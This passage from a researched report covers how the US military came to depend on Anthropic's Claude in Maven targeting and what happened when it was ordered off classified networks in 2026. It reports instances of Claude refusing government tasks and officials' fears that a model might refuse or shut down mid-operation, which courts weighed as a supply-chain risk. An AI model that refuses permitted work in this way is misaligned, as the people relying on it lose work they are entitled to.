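On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements covering both IL6 and IL7 with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed preventing "AI vendor lock" among the aims. Michael said the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In September he said that relying on only one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any company's model might fall behind.

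Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and xAI were established frontier developers whose models could potentially replace Claude, and all three had held awards since 2025. Michael classed Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle mainly supplies databases and cloud computing. These cloud providers can host a model, but hosting the same model on three clouds gives no protection if the model itself is the problem. Warren noted that Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model by July.

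The announcement did not mean that every model was ready. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were under contract while others were still settling details, and the department gave no start dates or prices. Warren complained in July that Congress had received no meaningful account of the terms, except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contracts and for the department's tests comparing different providers' models on the same task. In a shutdown, officials could use the test results to determine which jobs a second model could take over.

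Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, welcomed the deals as "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that much classified work is also paperwork, such as forms and talking points, and that people who can compare several models learn sooner where each one fails. On this view, much of what the models do on secret networks resembles what they do on GenAI.mil, and their use on secret networks doesn't prove that military operations depend on them.

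### Which arrangements create dependence

GenAI.mil has mostly made staff familiar with AI rather than dependent on it. In the spring, its average user sent about two prompts a week. An office that lost ChatGPT could switch to Gemini on the same site, though staff would have to rebuild their custom GPTs and might work more slowly for a while. The official who requires staff to use AI in all their work could quickly drop that rule. Some offices may depend on the platform more than average, especially if they have cut staff since December, but no public evidence identifies one.

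The 2025 awards created little operational dependence by themselves, since losing a prototype delays a future tool without disrupting current work. They led to dependence later, when the department put what the companies had built onto classified networks and arranged for OpenAI's engineers to help run it.

Operational dependence is most likely where a model runs inside classified software, as Claude did in Palantir's. In early 2026, users of that software had procedures built around the model and no approved alternative on the same network. Both conditions make switching harder, but whether the work would have failed without Claude depends on what the model was doing and whether enough people could still do it by hand.

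Having several models on the classified networks makes it easier for the department to obey an order to stop using one company's models. It would help much less if a halt order covered every provider, and the department's plan to become an "AI-first fighting force" means such an order would disrupt it more each year. In September its top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. That argument is about rivals abroad, and officials could make it even if no office depended on a model.

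Open-source models, which Michael described as a new effort for the department, would further complicate a halt order. If the military kept its own copy of a model on a secret network, the government would have to order its own forces to stop using it.

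## Claude in military operations: Maven, Venezuela and Iran

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented example of a frontier model used in military operations. By early 2026 it supplied the language functions of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence data and supporting military targeting. Reporters have linked Claude to the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and to the war on Iran that began on 28 February. Much of their reporting comes from unnamed sources, and the evidence that the military relied on Maven is much stronger than the evidence that it relied on Claude.

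### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic began working on government partnerships and security approvals in 2023, according to its court complaint against the Defense Department, the text of which appears in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was available in Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data. Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon Web Services the cloud, and Palantir an environment already accredited for data classified up to secret. Scientific American noted that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems.

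In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes it as less likely to refuse work on classified material and better at reading intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit.

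Anthropic's rivals had no partner like Palantir. Michael said on a podcast in March that they had also pursued large customers less aggressively and had not sent forward-deployed engineers, who work at a customer's site to build a product into its systems (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, 2026). Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported two large models on the classified networks, of which only Claude was a frontier model.

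Anthropic did not run the model itself on these networks. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that contractors run Claude for the department, including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model in such systems. Michael did not dispute this in his reply. The government's lawyer told the district court that he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, though an audit of the question was under way. In April Anthropic told an appeals court that it also could not see how the military used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

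If that is right, Anthropic could not have cut the military off in the middle of an operation, and an order for Anthropic to stop serving Claude would not by itself have stopped the copies on classified networks. The department or its contractors would have had to switch them off. Anthropic still had some influence over a deployed copy, because a model keeps the refusal habits it learned in training wherever it runs, and because the department needed Anthropic for newer versions.

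### What Maven does and what Claude adds

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to drone footage. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir's contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, when Maven had more than 20,000 users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number in 2026 at roughly 80,000 by assuming that the growth rate Palantir claims has continued.

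CSIS describes three problems that Maven was meant to solve. The military collected more video than its analysts could watch. Its sensors produced data in incompatible formats, so staff had to move information between systems by hand. The systems for finding a target were also separate from those for choosing a weapon. Cameron Stanley, the department's top AI officer, said in March that work now done in Maven used to take eight or nine systems.

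The table shows how a possible target moves through the software. The last column is an inference from the published descriptions, since neither Palantir nor the department has explained what happens to Maven without its language model.

| Step | What does the work | Likely effect of losing the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gather satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Data links (179 sources at Central Command in 2024) | None |
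| Mark possible targets in the images | Computer-vision models, with analysts checking the labels | None |
| Show targets, friendly forces and civilians on one map | Palantir's software | None |
| Search and summarise reports, and answer questions about them | Claude | Analysts search and read for themselves |
| Sort possible targets into lists and rank them | Claude together with Palantir's software | Slower, with more work by hand |
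| Propose aircraft or weapons, ranked by time, distance and fuel | A recommendation algorithm | Little or none |
| Order the strike | An officer | None |
| Assess the damage and revise the list | Sensor feeds and analysts, with Claude reading written reports | Slower |

Suppose an analyst types a question in ordinary English, asking which missile launchers in one district have moved since yesterday. Maven finds the relevant detections and reports and passes them to the model, which writes a short answer and perhaps includes a note that two reports conflict about one launcher. The analyst checks the answer against the images. Without the model, the analyst would have to know where to find the same information in Maven and read all of it.

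Palantir has several tools that work this way. One answers questions about documents users upload, and another lets users set up assistants with access to particular data. A third lets people who can't program build small functions that call the model. Claude also helps with paperwork, such as checking the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

The model comes closest to choosing targets when it helps rank them. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used Claude more like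 a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Even so, a ranking can affect who gets attacked, because officers with time to examine only 50 entries on a list of 200 will probably start at the top.

Claude's contribution to Maven's speed is hard to determine. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom CSIS quotes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. The best public evidence of Maven's value comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Claude reached Palantir's classified platform only in November 2024, so most or all of that reduction in staff came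 from the rest of the software. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting in the Iran war, and that Maven and the organisation using it mattered more.

### The capture of Maduro

US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 in a raid that killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban soldiers and guards but no Americans. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation itself, though Axios could not confirm what for. The Washington Post's *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026) cites a person familiar with the raid who said Palantir's technology and Claude had helped in the preparations. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

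No official has publicly described what Claude did, but Michael's comments about the raid imply that it had some part. He recalled asking himself what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in "the next fight like this one". Ma reports that when Michael took this worry to Hegseth, it was a "whoa moment" for the leadership, who saw that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

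The two sides dispute what prompted the worry. Officials say that an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir, in a way that suggested disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company was "trying to get classified information". Anthropic says it had only routine technical conversations with its partners, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied to Hegseth in person that the company had raised any concerns, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Both sides could be describing the same conversation, since a technical question can sound like an objection. Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about the executive's comment, but the court noted that he did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

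The dependence predated January. Claude had been on the classified networks for more than a year by then, and senior officials apparently gave little thought to what they would do without it until they suspected that Anthropic might object to a mission.

### The war on Iran

On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The attack on Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude.

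Officials have spoken openly about the scale of the campaign and about Maven. Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. CSIS puts the first day's total at more than 1,000, which it says was ten times what the military could have managed before Maven. Stanley explained at a Palantir conference how Maven builds a picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests a course of action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, did not name Claude but said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift data in seconds.

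The claims about Claude's part in the strikes on Iran come mainly from unnamed people. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Washington Post went furthest, reporting that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

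Michael named more routine uses to CBS: synthesising documents and making logistics and supply chains more efficient, "among other tasks" in CBS's paraphrase. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published two days before the war, gave a broader list that included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

These accounts are compatible. If Maven suggested hundreds of targets, computer vision may have found most of them and Claude may have sorted the written intelligence about them. But the reports don't separate the two contributions, and a newspaper that credits Maven's output to Claude may overstate how much the military would have lost without the model.

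### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, Central Command preliminarily concluded that American intelligence maps did not show the site's conversion to a school, and that the site had been placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime".

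Critics of the campaign blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Klare wrote in May that AI's role in the Minab strike was unclear.

Nobody has established publicly whether Claude had any role in selecting the school. Anthropic may not know either; it told the appeals court that it could not see how the military used the model. An old map could have misled a model or an analyst working without one. But a faster system leaves people less time to notice that the map is old. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become a formality.

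### How hard Claude was to replace

By the time of the war, most parts of the military used Claude daily, according to two people cited in a Washington Post report reprinted in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two other people who said Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and people adjust its wording until the model reliably does what they want. For example, a prompt might tell Claude to extract coordinates from a report so that another program can plot them on a map. A different model given the same prompt might write the coordinates in another format or add an explanation that the program cannot read, so someone has to test each prompt again when the model is replaced.

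The published estimates of how long a replacement would take run from minutes to a year and a half. They differ so much largely because they time different parts of the job:

- **Installing another model** is simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, which gives the time as minutes. Palantir describes its software as able to work with many models, and its commercial customers can pick one from a catalogue.
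- **Getting an equally powerful tool back on the classified networks** could take three months or longer, according to sources who spoke to Defense One before the ban.
- **Recertifying existing systems** that run on Anthropic's products could take months, a contractor said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification can take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an old one.
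- **Retraining people** has no published estimate. Kahn expects it to be slow because experienced users have learned where Claude tends to go wrong. With a new model they may go on checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new one's. The heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows, would have the most to relearn.

The quick estimate is therefore of little use for the winter of 2026, when the classified networks offered almost no alternatives. The shortage eased once rivals began to sign agreements for classified work, after which testing and retraining would account for more of the delay.

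Officials' statements about their dependence on Claude need careful reading because they varied with what the officials wanted. At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it. Michael described the "whoa moment" after the break, when the department was defending its decision to exclude the company. Anthropic was in court and had good reason to quote officials who said Claude was indispensable.

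Admissions that did not help the speaker are more convincing. While threatening to drop Anthropic, the senior official conceded that rival companies were "just behind" and told Axios that there would have to be an "orderly replacement". Anthropic's complaint quotes another official as saying that the department was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now". Staff and contractors also complained to Reuters about losing Claude after Hegseth ordered them to give it up, though they had little to gain by complaining.

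The military's use of Claude in Iran after the ban is weaker evidence of dependence than it may seem, because few commanders would change their software on the first day of a war, even if they could manage without it.

In the terms used for the flood relief office, Claude was at least a tool built into procedures, and removing it would have meant months of work. It is less clear whether any unit had reached operational dependence. Targeting cells that have shrunk from 2,000 people to 20 almost certainly can't keep up their pace without Maven. There is no comparable figure for Claude, and no public account of a unit trying to do its targeting work without it. If language models do make targeting five times faster, a list that took one hour with Claude would take five without it. That might not matter in a quiet month, but on a day with 1,000 targets it could keep the work from being done in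 time.

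## The Pentagon's order to remove Claude, February to October 2026

Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks when the government ordered it off them. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use the model for every lawful purpose, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Civilian agencies cut Claude off within days and were free to use it again within a month. The military, which went to war with Iran on 28 February, took until the autumn to remove it. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite rulings on the department's decision to label Anthropic a security risk.

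### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic restricts what customers do with Claude partly through training and partly through a usage policy in the contract. By January 2026, the policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Lin's ruling on the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The other main ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes such warfare as Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the strike. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

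In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

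Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought the model was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. These are partly claims about what current models can do, and they might stop being true as models improve. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would betray the purpose for which its founders started the company.

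The department objected to a supplier deciding such things at all. Its March statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the dispute was about "the military being able to use technology for all lawful purposes". Michael was also alarmed by a meeting on 4 December. He told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. He described this as Anthropic claiming an "approval role" in operations, while Judge Lin described it as an offer to permit exceptions. Under either description, the arrangement could have delayed a commander who urgently needed an exception.

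### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

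Excluding Anthropic would end the department's dependence on Claude, while compelling it to cooperate would let the dependence continue but remove the company's power to refuse. Hegseth may have kept both threats in place because he did not yet know whether the military could manage without the model.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. During the negotiations he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

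Trump announced his decision on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" that used it "at various levels" six months to stop. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic declared a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude even for non-military tasks, such as answering questions about employees' holidays.

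The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. DW reported that it required contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the military, and Amodei maintained that they could still use it in other projects. The two sides were still negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The department announced the designation the next day, and Amodei promised to challenge it in court.

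### The civilian agencies' month without Claude

Civilian agencies had no transition period, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a rapid cutoff. On the evening of the order, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Inside the State Department, the instruction was to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within a week, the Treasury had removed the models, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access and the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration went further and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

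On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where every worker had access to Claude, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department was apparently still finding out which of its offices needed the model after the decision to remove it. Judge Lin mentions no civilian service failures in her account of that week, which suggests that Claude was still a convenience for most of these agencies, or at most a tool they could work around for a few weeks.

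Contractors seem to have had more trouble. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and that workflows were in "disarray". Companies did not know which rules applied to products they sold to the government that already contained something made with Claude. Some contractors could switch to other models. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

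On 26 March, 27 days after the order, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the two formal designations. Agencies could use Claude again, but the injunction did not require them to. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency suspension.

Some agencies soon wanted more from Anthropic than before. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports cited by the judge, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use it, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

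By October HHS was planning to award Anthropic a contract without competition, and GSA had negotiated a new discount on Claude for civilian agencies. The exclusion had interrupted these agencies' use of the model but had not ended it.

### Moving the military off Claude

On 6 March, the Defense Department's chief information officer issued a memorandum ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Lin dates the memorandum to 5 March. The order covered all the department's systems and networks and its contractors' work.

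Judge Lin's summary of the memorandum does not name any mission that could keep Claude beyond the 180 days, but that period gave every military office already using the model the same relief as an exemption. CBS News confirmed that the model stayed in use in the war on Iran. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's top AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

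Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, records Anthropic's argument in court that the government could not consistently call the company a security risk and require it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The government's position is easier to defend if the risk lay in future versions. Anthropic could not alter the copies already on classified networks, so the department could keep running a version it had tested while refusing the next one. This distinction does not explain why part of the department would want Mythos, a new model.

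Replacing a model takes a lot of testing. Before the military uses a new version of Claude, cloud companies and the department check its security. They then give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. A rival's model presumably needs similar checks. Staff also had to rebuild the prompts and workflows they had written for Claude.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the military's classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. On 5 October news outlets reported a statement that use of Claude had stopped.

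| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the 6 March order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Order to remove Anthropic's products | 0 |
| 17 March | Stanley expects it to take over a month to start moving the Iran work | 11 |
| 2 September | The 180 days run out | 180 |
| 10 September | Michael reports 90% moved | 188 |
| 30 September | Michael's target for finishing | 208 |
| 5 October | Reports that use has ceased | 213 |

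The removal therefore overran its deadline by up to 33 days, or 18%. If the last users stopped on Michael's target date, it overran by 28 days. The six months that Trump allowed on 27 February ended on 27 August, and the removal finished at most 39 days after that. This is a modest delay for a job that involved testing and approving new models for classified systems.

Michael said in September that all the Maven and other Palantir work had switched to new models "months ago", but the BBC's sources disputed his timing for Maven. If Michael is right, the military replaced Claude fairly quickly in the system where it mattered most, and the remaining 10% was less important work or work on networks that were harder to reach. If the BBC's sources are right, the most dependent users were among the last to leave, and the official account understates how dependent the military was.

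Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, because he had pushed for it and the department was defending it in court. The BBC's sources may each have seen only part of a system with tens of thousands of users. Both accounts could be partly true if some Maven users switched in the spring while others were still working with Claude in the summer.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He cited no test results, and the users were probably comparing new models with a version of Claude that was several months old. Even so, nothing in his account suggests that the military lost much by switching.

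Michael told the same reporters that it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. He said the priority now was to have several, because each suited different missions.

### Two laws, two courts

The department had issued two designations against Anthropic at once, each under a separate law, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

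| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covering national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage the system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
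| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

Because of the April refusal, the military's removal of Claude went ahead even though Anthropic was winning in California. The three judges who issued the refusal, and later decided the case, weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the result "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

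In the California case, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their orders. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

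The remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic, which the memorandum tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin did not think officials feared sabotage, since they had also threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, continued to negotiate with it after designating it, and were discussing the use of Mythos with it. Her ruling protected Anthropic from a punishment, but she wrote that the department is free to choose another supplier.

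Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agreed with the judge that national security concerns cannot end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

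In the D.C. Circuit's decision, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, started from the wording of the 2018 law, which applies when anyone at all could "manipulate" how a product is built or run in a way that stops it from working. Katsas concluded that motive does not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a company that builds a refusal into its product for admirable reasons can be a supply chain risk.

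The majority then asked whether Anthropic could manipulate Claude in this sense. The company replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" in the copies the military runs. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

Suppose the Pentagon holds a copy of Claude on a sealed network. Anthropic cannot access that copy, but rival armed forces may have better models within a year, so the Pentagon wants the next version. Anthropic can train that version to refuse more tasks, and the Pentagon may not find every change in testing. On this reasoning, a customer that needs updates depends on its provider's intentions even if it keeps its own copy.

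The majority had some evidence that refusals could interfere with government work. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro had left the department unsure what the model would do. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of such models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

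Judge Lin had taken a milder view of Claude's refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. She saw no sign that the company had acted maliciously or that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. A judge looking for sabotage would see a fault that the supplier repaired, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the same kind of refusal shows that a provider's training decisions can stop the government's work.

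The law also requires the department to consider less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It rejected the free speech claim because it thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would not have acted on the company's support for AI regulation alone. The majority left the final balancing of risks to the president and the defence secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

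Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something similarly deceptive to the other items in its list, which include sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She also warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

As her warning suggests, the main difficulty with the majority's reasoning is that every provider trains its models and could build new refusals into the next version. OpenAI and xAI have the same power over their models as Anthropic has over Claude, so Anthropic differed in refusing to sign. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's statements suggest that it had different threats in mind.

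The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the other law. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the majority found that it was responding to the refusal of a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed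 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered this case.

In the meantime, the military's exclusion of Claude stands, but civilian agencies can buy Claude. Defence contractors have to work out how much of their own business the exclusion covers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely.

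### How far dependence held the government back

The government gave up the only frontier model on its classified networks just before a war. Officials can therefore act against a model even when they depend on it. Their dependence even seems to have been one reason for the order, since it alarmed Michael and Hegseth so much after the Maduro raid.

The order is weaker evidence about how the government would treat a dangerous model. Officials wanted the military to keep using AI, but with fewer limits, and they acted against Anthropic because it would not remove the last two. If the model itself were dangerous, the same wish for capable AI would be a reason to keep it running.

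The timetable also fits the argument that dependence makes governments hesitate. Agencies that could easily do without Claude lost it within hours or days, while the military, where a misbehaving model could do the most harm, kept it for seven months. Defenders of the order can reply that a sudden cut-off during a war would have endangered troops, and that the tested copies were not the problem. Both replies are reasonable, but officials could also make them about a model that really was dangerous.

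Models from OpenAI and xAI were also available, and they took over much of Claude's work. After the dispute, the military had more suppliers, but its need for frontier models had not decreased. The government mostly faced a few months of extra work, while Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Legal obstacles did little to slow the removal. Hegseth signed the formal designation four days after Trump's order, and the 2018 law allows a department that claims urgency to exclude a supplier first and hear its objections later. Replacing the model took almost all of the 213 days, even though Claude's supplier had offered to help and several rivals were eager for the work. If the danger had required the military to stop using Claude within a week, the forces fighting Iran would have had to work without a frontier model for months, and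 nobody has shown publicly whether they could have.

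## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, while the Defense Department was still removing Claude from its networks, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the US government. Formally, the order only required Anthropic to get a licence, but in practice it worked as a withdrawal order. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), this was the first time the US government had stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model.

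### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that helps both those who defend networks and those who attack them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations an earlier version, Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

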